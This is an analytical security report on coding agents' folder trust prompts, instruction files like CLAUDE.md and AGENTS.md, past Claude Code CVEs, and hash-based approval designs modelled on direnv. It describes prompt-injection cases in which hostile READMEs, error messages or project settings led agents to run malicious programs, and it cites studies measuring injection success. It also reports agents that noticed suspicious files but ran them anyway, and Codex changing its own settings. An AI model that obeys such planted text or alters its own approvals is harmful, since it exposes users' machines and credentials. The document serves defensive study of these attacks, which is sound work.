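If a model's refusals are not dependable enough, the user has to make a decision before the agent acts on an instruction file. The main coding agents could include this decision in the folder trust prompt they already show when a user first opens a folder. Accepting that prompt turns on the project's settings and automation together. Extending it to instruction files would take little work, and Claude Code and Codex already withhold a project's instruction file from the model until the user trusts the folder. How much this helps depends on what users agree to when they accept, and security researchers and Anthropic disagree about that.

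### From code editors to coding agents

By 2021 a project opened in VS Code could contain tasks, debugger settings and extension options, any of which could make the editor run a program. Microsoft responded that year by adding Workspace Trust, which asks whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in the folder. If the user says no, VS Code opens the folder in Restricted Mode, where the user can read and edit the code but tasks, debugging and many extensions are disabled.

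Restricted Mode suits an editor because people often open a project only to read it. Refusing to trust a project is harder for someone who needs to run it, and attackers have exploited this. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign that Microsoft described, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task from the project. A job applicant who has to complete an exercise in that folder has a good reason to trust it and no real way to judge the author.

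### What each agent holds back

Claude Code shows its trust dialog when the user starts an interactive session in a folder they have not yet trusted. Until they accept, the project's settings can restrict the agent but can't give it new powers. According to Anthropic, rules that forbid a command or require a prompt apply at once, while rules that let a command run without asking, and access to extra folders, take effect only after acceptance. The dialog lists these pending rules and folders. Acceptance covers the whole repository except any repositories nested inside it. Claude Code normally saves the answer, but in the user's home directory it keeps it for only one session, presumably because saved trust there would cover almost all the user's files.

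In an interactive session, the model can't read CLAUDE.md until the user accepts the trust prompt, because Claude Code sends the model no requests before then. Anthropic introduced this behaviour in December 2025 as a fix for another problem. Accepting allows the instruction file along with everything else the prompt was blocking. A user who wants the agent without the file can change a separate setting, Project instructions, so that Claude Code reads only the instructions their organisation manages. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so a repository can't switch its instructions back on.

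According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex has not loaded hooks from untrusted projects since version 0.122.0, and later versions also require the user to review each hook, with approval tied to the hook's exact definition. AGENTS.md is subject only to the project trust check, and Forever Security's tests in the Downloads folder showed that this check may require little of users, who might not remember making a decision.

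Gemini CLI has the most informative prompt of the group, but Google's *Trusted Folders* describes the feature as off by default. When it is on, the program scans the folder before asking, and the dialog lists any custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and settings that would override the user's own. It also flags settings that approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. If the user declines, the agent still works, in what Google calls safe mode. It ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool use, even if the user normally lets tools run without asking.

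Google is less clear about GEMINI.md, which the dialog doesn't list. Safe mode turns off "automatic memory loading", which could cover instruction files, but the explanation mentions only files from folders named in the project's settings. If GEMINI.md reaches the model in safe mode, the user still decides whether to run each command.

Google's dialog also offers to trust the parent folder and everything in it. If someone keeps all their projects in one folder and chooses this option, they will see no prompt for a stranger's repository they later clone there. Claude Code would show a prompt, because it doesn't extend trust in a folder to a separate repository inside it.

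The command-line agents from Cursor and GitHub Copilot have similar prompts. In *TrustFall*, Utevsky compared them with those of Claude Code and Gemini CLI in May 2026 for Adversa, an AI security company. Cursor's prompt warned about MCP servers without saying which ones, and Copilot's asked only about trusting the folder. Acceptance was the default in all four, so the user only had to press Enter. The comparison covers MCP servers and doesn't show when Cursor and Copilot load instruction files.

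| Agent | What the prompt names | Does the instruction file wait for trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules and extra folders | Yes, in interactive sessions |
| Codex | Hooks, in a second review | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, if the user turns the feature on | Commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and overridden settings | Unclear |
| Cursor | MCP servers in general | Unclear |
| Copilot | Only the folder | Unclear |

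### Projects that acted before the user answered

A trust prompt is useful only if the program does nothing risky while it waits for the answer. This is difficult because an agent usually reads a project's settings to find out how to start. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three weaknesses that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code.

| Weakness | Report to Anthropic | Fix | Public advisory |
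|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran with no approval of their own | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| MCP servers started before the answer (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| The user's API key left the machine before the answer (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 |

In the first case, the user had already accepted the trust dialog. The dialog warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which the researchers took to mean that it would ask again before running a hook. But the calculator they used as a harmless stand-in for an attack opened as soon as they accepted. Anthropic responded by strengthening the dialog's warning.

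The new dialog mentioned that a project's MCP servers could run commands, so the researchers looked for a way to start one without the user's agreement. Claude Code has two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, and a project could include them in its own settings file. Claude Code applied these settings before the user answered the dialog, so the calculator opened while the dialog was still on screen. According to Miggo's listing of the flaw, the victim only had to start Claude Code in the untrusted folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making the servers wait for the user's approval.

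The third weakness exposed data without running any program from the project. A project setting could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests, and Claude Code began sending these requests, each containing the user's API key, before the user had answered the dialog. Whoever received the key could run up charges and access files that the user's colleagues kept in the same online workspace. The early requests also seemed to include file names and recent commit messages from the repository, so a little text from an untrusted project was reaching the model before the user had agreed to anything.

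According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic fixed this by holding back every request until the user accepts the prompt. The fix was meant to protect the key, but it now also keeps CLAUDE.md from the model until then. Utevsky instead describes the fix as a ban on that setting in project files. The difference matters because a delay alone would still let a project redirect the traffic after the user accepts.

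CVE-2026-33068, published in March 2026, was a flaw that made Claude Code skip the trust dialog if a project's settings turned off permission prompts. CraftedSignal attributes this to the order in which the program loaded its configuration. Version 2.1.53 fixed the flaw. In a table of past flaws, Utevsky lists the fix as a ban on the setting in project files, but elsewhere in the same report describes the setting as still allowed there, with a red warning. The second description is probably right, since Anthropic dates the ban to a much later version, 2.1.257.

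On 30 April 2026, researchers described more ways that Claude Code had run a project's code before its trust dialog appeared. Anthropic had fixed these flaws in December without publicity.

Even the program's own checks can be a risk before the user trusts a folder. Claude Code applies the permissions in a project's personal settings file without asking for trust, because Git normally leaves that file out of the repository. A hostile project could include a file with the same name, so Claude Code treats the file as part of the repository if Git tracks it. However, checking this requires running Git, which can start a program named in the folder's configuration. Anthropic solved this by making Claude Code wait for trust before it runs the check.

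These cases cause little disagreement. Anthropic treated it as a vulnerability when a project ran code or sent data before the user agreed, much as Git's developers do when cloning a repository runs code.

### What starts once the user accepts

TrustFall describes what happens after the user accepts the prompt. The repository defines an MCP server and includes one of the settings that approve it in advance. When the user trusts the folder, the server starts as an ordinary program on their machine before they type a request, and it can read files well outside the project. Utevsky got this result with all four agents, and on a build server, where no prompt appears.

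In August Datadog Security Labs found that Codex started a project's MCP server immediately in a trusted folder, with no second review. The researchers had been looking for something other than a hook that could run between acceptance and the first request, because Codex's separate review of hooks seemed a useful control.

In Claude Code, they used a project setting that changes where it looks for other programs. Claude Code runs Git during startup to collect information about the repository, and with this setting it ran a file from the repository instead. The model had not yet responded, and the user had not approved any shell command. According to Anthropic's changelog, since 9 November 2026 Claude Code on Windows has ignored search locations given relative to the current folder when it starts programs such as Git.

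Datadog's researchers doubt that toolmakers can close such routes one at a time, because any program may treat a value in its environment as something to run. King had said much the same about Git's configuration in 2017. The Datadog researchers advise people to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine that holds no passwords. Datadog sells a monitoring product for coding agents, but following this advice doesn't require buying it.

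None of these routes needs an instruction file or depends on the model's judgement, but accepting the trust prompt authorises them along with any instruction file. A user who trusts a folder so that the agent can learn the test command from CLAUDE.md may also be starting a server they have never heard of.

### The dispute over informed consent

Anthropic's security team reviewed TrustFall and declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Utevsky reports that the company considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 violated the boundary because code ran before the user had accepted the dialog. A user who accepts consents to the full configuration, so the boundary is working as designed if a server starts afterwards.

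Utevsky objects only that the dialog fails to inform users of what they are permitting, and doesn't contest the boundary Anthropic has set. The dialog that Anthropic introduced after Check Point's first report warned that a project's MCP servers could execute code, and let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. Version 2.1 replaced it with a "quick safety check" that asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Utevsky argues that a reasonable person would take this as a question about the code in the folder, and wouldn't expect a program to start immediately with access to their passwords and other projects.

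Utevsky goes too far in one heading by claiming that this dialog "no longer mentions code execution", since it contains the word "execute". The word "here" is misleading, because an MCP server is not confined to the folder. A user who has thought about the risk to one project may not have thought about the risk to the rest of the machine.

Utevsky also finds the warnings inconsistent. At the time, a project that tried to turn off permission prompts triggered a separate red warning with refusal selected by default, while a project that approved its own MCP servers triggered only the general question. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer on one of them rather than a sign that the other lacks a boundary. This is a fair description of how the program is built, but it doesn't help users much, because both settings can expose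 everything in their account. The more reliable attack also had the weaker warning, since a server's program is certain to run, whereas an agent without permission prompts does harm only if the model issues a harmful command.

Anthropic's earlier conduct gives Adversa's complaint some support. The hooks that Check Point reported in July 2025 also ran after the user had accepted, and Anthropic published an advisory and rewrote the dialog. The two decisions may be consistent if Anthropic corrects false statements in the dialog but doesn't undertake to make it complete. The 2025 wording implied a further request for permission that never came, while the 2026 wording only omits information.

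It is unclear how many users misunderstand the dialog. Utevsky writes, plausibly but without measurements, that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week. The report records a reply only from Anthropic. After that reply, Adversa extended its tests to the other three agents and concluded that it had found an industry convention rather than one vendor's mistake.

Claude Code has changed since Utevsky tested version 2.1.129. The trust dialog, which listed nothing then, now lists the permission rules and folders a project would add. A project can no longer turn off permission prompts through its own settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also asks separately before it uses a project's MCP servers in an interactive session. But according to the documentation, Claude Code ignores approvals committed to the repository if the folder is untrusted, which suggests that they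 still take effect once the user trusts it. If so, the central part of TrustFall remains.

Utevsky would accept such approvals only from places the repository can't write to, such as the user's own settings, and says nobody has a legitimate reason to commit them. Donenfeld and Vanunu think there is a legitimate reason, because the settings let a whole team get the same tools without any set-up. Anthropic likewise encourages teams to commit shared permissions and hooks. The convenience is small, since without it each team member would only have to approve each server once. Anyone can already refuse these approvals for their whole machine in Claude Code's managed settings, which organisations use for policy and a project can't override.

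### What each view implies for instruction files

Anthropic holds that interactive sessions already satisfy the first premise of the argument for protecting instruction files. CLAUDE.md does nothing until the user accepts the folder trust prompt, and Anthropic treats accepting as consent to the project, including its instructions. On this view, the trust boundary is working as designed even if the agent then follows a hostile line in the file.

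This is reasonable for a project the user wrote or works on with colleagues. It works less well for a stranger's repository, because the user often doesn't know yet whether to trust it and may be starting the agent to find out what the code does. VS Code and Gemini CLI let the user decline and continue with fewer powers, but the Claude Code dialog that Utevsky tested had no such option.

However, Anthropic does not treat trusting a folder as consent to every command that an instruction file might prompt. Claude Code then applies permission rules, which the text of CLAUDE.md can't change. When it asks before each sensitive command, the user can still refuse one that the file prompted, so a poorly informed answer to the trust prompt does less damage.

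But Anthropic now makes auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, and in that mode a second model, a classifier, reviews most actions in the user's place. For many people, the trust dialog may therefore be the last decision they make before a command runs. The classifier may also let through hostile instructions that look like routine work, as agents did in published tests. Even a very good classifier wouldn't meet the premise as stated, which requires the user to decide.

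Adversa's view implies that trust prompts should disclose more. This is fairly simple for an MCP server, because the prompt can show the server's name and the program it would start. For an instruction file, the prompt could at least include a line such as "This project contains instructions that the agent will treat like your own." Google's dialog already lists five kinds of project content, and adding GEMINI.md to the list would take little work.

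Such a line would probably change few decisions, because it would appear in nearly every project set up for coding agents and people would stop noticing it. It would also describe only the file's power, not how its author has used it. Showing the full text would be more honest, but a long file would probably go unread. The informed consent Adversa wants is achievable for servers and hooks. With instruction files, users can understand the general risk, but few could judge the text in front of them.

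This makes it more important to separate the decisions. At present, a single answer authorises the instruction file, the permission rules and, in some agents, programs that start automatically. Bjarmason found the same all-or-nothing fault in Git's safe.directory. If users could accept a project's instructions but refuse its settings, and then approve commands one by one, they could use AGENTS.md without trusting the whole repository. Gemini CLI's safe mode comes close to this, if it does load GEMINI.md. The drawback, limited to projects the user has declined to trust, is a return to the frequent permission prompts that auto mode was meant to reduce.

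Splitting the question would not limit how long an answer lasts. Claude Code and Gemini CLI store trust by the folder's location, as safe.directory does, so an old answer also covers whatever a later update puts in the folder, including a rewritten CLAUDE.md.

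## Approval tied to the contents of a file

An approval can instead cover one file's exact contents and lapse when they change. direnv, which Maitin-Shepard mentioned to Git's developers as a tool with an allowlist, works this way. It is a useful model for instruction files because it also deals with files that arrive with a repository and can take effect before the user has opened them.

### How direnv decides whether to load a file

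Developers use direnv to set environment variables separately for each project. These are named values, such as a database address, that programs read when they start. direnv loads them from a file called .envrc in the project's folder. Most .envrc files only set a few variables, but each is a shell script and can run any command. According to direnv's manual, without a safeguard, an .envrc file in any repository or archive could wipe a user's hard drive as soon as the user entered the folder.

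The safeguard works like this:

1. Before each shell prompt, direnv looks for an .envrc in the current folder and the folders above it.
2. It computes a hash from the file's path and contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different one.
3. It checks whether the user has approved that hash. The approvals are in the user's home directory, outside the project.
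4. If it finds no approval, it prints a message saying so and runs nothing from the file.
5. The user can read the file and run `direnv allow`, which records the approval.
6. direnv then runs the file in a separate shell and copies the resulting variables into the user's own shell. It removes them when the user leaves the folder.

Any edit changes the hash, so direnv blocks the file again until the user repeats step 5. The hash also covers the file's path, so a copy of an approved file in another project needs its own approval. This makes sense for a script, because a line that runs the setup file in the current folder can do something different in each folder.

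`direnv deny` withdraws an approval. `direnv edit` opens the file in an editor and approves it afterwards, so people do not have to separately approve text they have just written.

Since 2018 users have also been able to use a whitelist to exempt folders or single files from the check. According to direnv's manual, the program then loads any matching file regardless of its contents, even if the user had denied it before. The manual advises great care because anyone who can write to an exempted folder, including collaborators on a repository, can run code on the user's computer. The whitelist therefore works like folder trust and has the same weakness.

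### What an approved file brings with it

An .envrc can use the functions source_env and source_up to load a second .envrc, which direnv's security framework does not check, according to its manual. A user who approves a one-line .envrc may therefore also be approving a long script in a parent folder, along with every later version of it. The maintainers added a warning about this in February 2017, according to direnv's changelog.

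The function watch_file makes direnv reload the environment when a listed file changes, but it doesn't require a new approval. Another function, require_allowed, ties the approval to further files, so the user has to run `direnv allow` again if one of them is changed, removed or added. It needs version 2.38.0, which came out after July 2025, more than eight years after the warning. For projects that use pixi, a package manager whose files can define scripts, direnv now adds those files automatically. In other cases, the author of the .envrc has to list the files. This protects users against later tampering if the author is honest, but a hostile author can leave files off the list.

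The most thorough arrangement is source_url, which loads a script from the web only if its contents match a hash written in the .envrc. Nobody can substitute a different script without editing the .envrc, and that edit cancels the user's approval.

### How other tools define an approval

In Emacs, users approve settings rather than files. A text file can list variables for Emacs to set when the user opens it, and some of these variables can make Emacs run code. According to GNU Emacs' *Safety of File Variables*, the editor applies known safe values, such as a whole number for the column where lines wrap, without asking. If the list has any other value, Emacs shows the entire list and asks whether to apply it. The user can accept the list once or record its values as safe. If the user records them, Emacs will accept the same values in every other file. The user can't record values for the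 riskiest variables from that prompt.

An Emacs user can therefore rewrite the rest of a file repeatedly without being prompted. Bjarmason wanted something like this for Git. The Emacs design probably interrupts people less than any other discussed here, but it depends on named settings, which an instruction file doesn't have. Newer versions of Emacs also let the user approve a whole folder, including any risky variables.

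Neovim, another text editor, is closer to direnv. Its *secure.lua* stores one hash for each file path and prompts the user again when the contents no longer match. In version 0.11.6 the user can ignore, view, deny or allow the file, and ignoring it is the default. A denial applies to the path, so the file's author can't trigger another prompt by editing it. Users can also approve folders, but Neovim doesn't hash their contents, and the prompt includes a warning that the decision depends only on the folder's name.

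Neovim also reads the file only once, then hashes that text and passes it on for use. A program that checked a file and then read it again could load text that had changed in between. Agents would need similar care. Claude Code, for example, rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk during long sessions.

The debugger GDB can automatically load scripts that accompany the program being debugged, but only from a list of trusted locations called the safe path. AMD's *Security restriction for auto-loading*, from the manual for AMD's version of GDB, says the list is meant for system folders that only the administrator can write to. GDB does not consider the scripts' contents when deciding whether to load them. That is reasonable for system folders but much less so for a folder of cloned projects, which users can also add to the list.

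mise, which selects the right versions of programming tools for each project, offers both approaches. In what mise calls paranoid mode, the program stores a hash of each configuration file, and any edit makes the file untrusted again. Outside that mode, mise usually trusts a project's configuration automatically when the user types a mise command in a terminal, and prints a message to say so. devenv, which sets up development environments, approves the whole project folder, and devenv's *Auto Activation* lists this as a difference from direnv.

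| Tool | What the user approves | When the approval lapses |
|---|---|---|
| direnv | One .envrc in its present form and place | When the contents or the path change |
| Neovim | One file in its present form | When the contents change |
| Emacs | Particular values of settings, in any file | Only when the user removes them |
| GDB | A folder or file, by location | Only when the user removes it |
| mise, paranoid mode | One configuration file in its present form | When the contents change |
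| devenv | A project folder | Only when the user revokes it |

### Codex and its hooks

Among coding agents, Codex has the closest equivalent to direnv in its review of hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs, this review has relied on hashes since version 0.129.0. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that Codex marks a new or changed hook for review and skips it until the user trusts it. Adding a hook leaves the other approvals intact, so the user has to review only the new one. An organisation can approve hooks centrally, and a command-line flag bypasses the review for automated jobs that have checked the hooks by other means.

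A hook's definition is usually little more than an event and a command. In OpenAI's own example of a project hook, the command runs a Python script stored in the same repository. Datadog's researchers found in August 2026 that approving a hook did not cover the contents of such scripts. If someone changed the script but not the definition, the hash would still match. Direnv's require_allowed was designed to close this gap.

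Approving instruction files leaves the same gap. Approval of an AGENTS.md that names `npm test` does not cover the files that define the tests, so a hash of the instruction file would not have detected the malicious code in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

### The same design for an instruction file

Codex could extend its review of hooks to AGENTS.md. Any harness could hash each instruction file before adding it to the model's context and leave out any whose current contents the user had not approved. The agent could still start, as Codex does when it skips a hook, but it would work without the project's guidance until the user approved the files.

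The first time the harness finds an instruction file, it has to show the user the whole text. This could interrupt a task, since Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the model opens a file there. The harness could instead gather every instruction file at the start and ask for approval once. In a project like OpenAI's, with 88 AGENTS.md files, the user would have to read a lot of text that the agent might never load.

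The harness can't tell from the disk who changed a file, so someone who edits AGENTS.md in an ordinary editor would be asked to approve their own changes. An equivalent of `direnv edit` would avoid that. A pull might bring in several commits that change the file, but the user would only need to approve the final version.

Switching branches is more awkward, because branches are parallel versions of the project and their instruction files may differ. direnv keeps earlier approvals (its manual lists a separate command for clearing old ones), so a user who returns to an approved version isn't asked again. Neovim keeps only the latest hash for each path, so someone who moves back and forth between two branches with different files would be asked every time. Agents would do better to follow direnv, although an outdated version would then stay approved even if the maintainers had good reason to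 correct it.

Claude Code inserts the text of imported files itself, so it could include them all in the hash, whereas direnv relies on the author to list them. It could not do this for a document that the instructions only tell the agent to read, because the model opens that document later with its ordinary reading tool. The approval prompt should also show the file as it is on disk, including any HTML comments that Claude Code strips on loading.

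Edits by the agent are the hardest case, because people reasonably ask agents to record new conventions in AGENTS.md and automatic approval would be convenient. It is safer to let the approval lapse and show the user what the agent wrote, since an agent that had been misled once could otherwise leave instructions for every later session. A check on contents would also have helped in NVIDIA's test, in which a malicious dependency wrote its own AGENTS.md during a build. Trust in the folder would have covered the new file, whereas the check would have required the user's approval before the harness loaded it. The agent might still have read it as an ordinary file.

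As with npm's approvals, this protection fails if the agent can run the approval command itself or edit the stored approvals, much as Codex changed its own settings in Forever Security's tests. mise ignores a project's attempts to change most of the settings that control trust, so a repository can't approve itself. A coding agent also needs a restriction, probably enforced by a sandbox, that prevents its tools from changing the user's approvals.

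### What the approvals would cost

If each developer works in five repositories and the instruction file in each changes three times a week, each developer would have 15 approvals a week and a team of ten would have 150. At two minutes each, the team would spend five hours a week on approvals, which is a lot of time for protection against a rare attack.

But three edits a week is probably far too high. The 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues studied averaged 7.6 commits each, or 6.6 edits if the first commit created the file. At three edits a week, the average file would have been only about two weeks old when the researchers collected them in January 2026. The name AGENTS.md had been in use for about eight months by then, so an average age of three to six months is a more plausible guess.

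| Assumption | Edits per file per week | Approvals per developer per week | Team of ten, per week | Team's time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3 | 15 | 150 | 5 hours |
| Average file three months old | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25 | About 50 minutes |
| Average file six months old | 0.25 | 1.3 | 13 | About 25 minutes |

These figures could be too high or too low. A pull that combines several edits needs only one approval, which lowers the count, while imports and instruction files in subfolders raise it. The sample came from popular open-source projects, and a company whose developers work with agents all day may well adjust its instructions more often.

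The first reading would take longer than the later approvals. Forty-two of the 100 files were over 200 lines. If a line has ten words and people read 250 words a minute, a 200-line file takes eight minutes. Five such files would take each developer 40 minutes and the team of ten nearly seven hours, about the time the team would spend on two to four months of later approvals at the rates in the last two rows. The longest file in the sample, at 1,477 lines, would take about an hour, and few people are likely to spend that long reading instructions meant for a machine before approving them.

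### Approval by habit

All these estimates assume that people read what they approve. Research on browser warnings suggests that whether they do depends on the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's encryption. People may learn to ignore a warning that is usually a false alarm.

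Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most commands an agent proposes are presumably harmless, so a careful user would approve most prompts too. But people who nearly always give the same answer tend to stop thinking about the question.

Approving would be the right answer even more often for instruction files. If one change in 10,000 were hostile, a developer who approved 2.5 changes a week would see a hostile one about every 77 years on average. The risk would be much higher for someone who often clones strangers' projects than for someone who works only with colleagues. But for most people, approving without reading would almost never do harm, and they would get no practice in spotting a hostile change.

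Careless approval is also a problem in older tools, and some have made it harder. Neovim's developers removed the one-key option to allow a file in July 2025 because users could easily press it by mistake. Neovim's trust command only approves a file that is open in the editor, so the text is at least on the screen. Other tools make it easy to stop being asked. mise's prompt has an "All" answer that accepts every prompt a command raises. Chamont's *Auto-loading safe path problem with GDB* reproduces a GDB warning that includes the exact line for switching the protection off completely, which a developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to copy.

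A careful reader can also be fooled. A new employee, for instance, would have had little reason to doubt the gateway instructions in Forever Security's hostile CLAUDE.md. A matching hash proves only that the text is the one the user approved. If the user misjudged it, the harness will keep loading it without asking for approval again until someone edits the file.

### Asking less often and showing more

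Showing only the changes solves part of this problem. One new line about a gateway is much easier to notice alone than among 300 lines about code style, and reading it takes a few seconds instead of several minutes. The harness would need to keep a copy of the text the user last approved, because a hash can show that a file has changed but not what changed. LazyWorktree, a small tool for managing copies of a Git project, stores only hashes and tells users to look up the difference with Git themselves, which many probably won't do. Showing changes also doesn't help someone who has just cloned a stranger's repository, because on the first load there is no earlier version to compare with.

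LazyWorktree's documentation also warns that a change in spacing alone cancels an approval. A harness could ignore such changes, but only with care, because an attacker can hide instructions in invisible characters, as Pillar Security demonstrated. Adding those characters changes the hash but not the visible text. Unless the harness displays them, the user will be asked to approve a change that looks empty, and will reasonably approve it.

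The most effective way to reduce approval requests would be to ask only about changes by outside authors. Most edits to a team's instruction file come from the team, so skipping them would leave few requests in an ordinary week. But the harness can't trust the author name in a commit, because Git records whatever name and email address the committer has configured. It would have to rely on cryptographic signatures or on the hosting site's record of who submitted the change. Even those fail if an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, as happened to the maintainer of keyv in the ChainDrop attack. An agent's commits may also carry the name of the user it works for.

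rippy, a small safety tool for coding agents, shows how far this kind of relaxation can go. It hashes a project's configuration file, but it can also record trust for the repository as a whole, after which it accepts changes to the configuration without asking. That removes the interruptions and most of the benefit of the hash along with them.

Requesting approval for fewer changes would also make the remaining requests more informative. About a quarter of the files that dos Santos and colleagues studied had never changed. If a harness requested approval for one of those, or for an AGENTS.md that nobody remembers putting in a Downloads folder, the user would have a reason to be suspicious before reading the file.

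## The objection that any text can steer an agent

One objection to singling out instruction files is that guarding one file only moves the attack to another. Suppose a user reads a project's AGENTS.md, approves its exact contents and starts the agent. Within a minute or two, the agent may also have read the README, a dozen source files, the output of a failing test and a page of online documentation. The user approved none of these, and a hostile sentence in any of them might lead the agent to run a command. Moving the attack is easy, since anyone who can edit a project's AGENTS.md can usually edit its README too. On this view, approvals would take up users' time without making them safer, and toolmakers should instead limit what an agent can do, whatever it has read.

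### Attacks that needed no instruction file

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) describes a test by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. The user asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. The agent followed the setup notes, met an error and ran the command that the error message recommended. That command started a setup script, which fetched another command from outside the repository and executed it. This gave the attacker a shell on the user's machine, while the terminal showed only a routine message.

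The harmful command was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could have found it there. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the repository contained no malicious code, which is a little generous, since a script that runs whatever it receives from a stranger's server is itself suspicious. But the attack didn't need an AGENTS.md, because an error message led the agent to act.

A month later, AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack called Friendly Fire. AI Now is a policy research group that opposes the rush to use AI agents for cyber defence. Its researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map, and asked Claude Code, in auto mode, and Codex, in a similar mode, to test its security. The README presented one of the added scripts as the project's own security check, and the script started a malicious program.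 The agents inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it.

In some runs Claude Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Claude Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it. Both ran the program anyway. AI Now Institute repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. It also says the attack does not require the user to accept a folder trust prompt, presumably because the user gave the agent a path to the library instead of starting it there.

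The README worked because it looked like ordinary documentation. In a cruder case from the same brief, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

Hostile or dangerous text can reach an agent from outside the repository. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI agents and links to its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covered 584,107 of these files and found prompt injections in a few. Files that point to a software package or domain name that nobody has registered may be more common. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains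 of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found such files on 120 sites, or about 2%.

The researchers registered a handful of those names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed. Records of what started each installation showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Hermes. Nobody had planted a hostile instruction, so a scanner that looks for suspicious wording would have found none. The companies' own documentation was out of date or wrong, and anybody could have registered the missing package names. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists two remedies, cleaner documentation and agents that don't treat documentation as executable instructions, but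 the second nearly restates the problem.

Attackers have also used stray text outside the laboratory. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an attack that began with the title of a GitHub issue installed an unrequested agent on the machines of thousands of people who used Cline, a coding assistant.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement. It tested 19 models on 40 long tasks in an isolated environment, with hostile instructions placed in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and in between 3.2% and 41.9% of runs for individual models. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs, so when an attack failed, the model had usually just carried on with its task.

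There is now little doubt that text outside instruction files can steer an agent. But the objection holds only if attacks work about as well from that text as from instruction files, and the evidence for this is more mixed.

### What an instruction file adds

The harness loads an AGENTS.md at the top of the project whichever files the model opens, but a hostile README does nothing unless the agent opens it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to look through the project's documentation before starting coding tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and the to-do list in under 5% of its runs. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, opened the main README in roughly nine out of ten sessions. When they moved the hostile text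 into source files, the attack's success rate fell from 38% two folders down to 8.5% four folders down, partly because the agent opened the deeper files less often.

The text of AGENTS.md also remains in the prompt throughout the agent loop, according to dos Santos and colleagues. When the harness compresses the conversation, it may reduce a README the agent read earlier to a line in a summary. Claude Code, however, reloads the main CLAUDE.md after compression and in every later session.

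Authority is harder to demonstrate than either of these. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

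Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority. Claude Code also tells the model that it must follow the file exactly as written. Codex does not, yet it followed the file slightly more often, so this wording is probably not the cause.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The file contained an explicit order, such as to use a particular function for messages, while the code contained only examples that did something else. A model might follow an explicit order over an example wherever the order appears. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same sentence in both the file and the code.

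### The same instruction in different places

Few researchers have made this comparison with a real instruction file. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) has the clearest comparison. The researchers gave a group of cooperating agents five small Python programs to repair. For each program, they wrote one hostile instruction and tried it in five places. Each instruction asked for something that could pass as maintenance, such as running a utility from the project, and the researchers checked the disk afterwards to see whether an agent had done it.

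| Location of the instruction | Successes when all agents shared one set of permissions | Successes when each agent had its own permissions |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| README | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Skill file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Comment in source code | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Test output | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The middle column gives a rough estimate of how well an attack would work if a guard on AGENTS.md were perfect and the attacker moved to the README. The success rate would fall from 73% to 47%, so the attack would still succeed nearly two-thirds as often. Even that drop may be due to chance. If the two places were equally effective, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 26% by Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples. For the gap between AGENTS.md and test output, the probability is about 3%, so chance is a less plausible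 explanation. All the runs used one small model, qwen3.5-flash.

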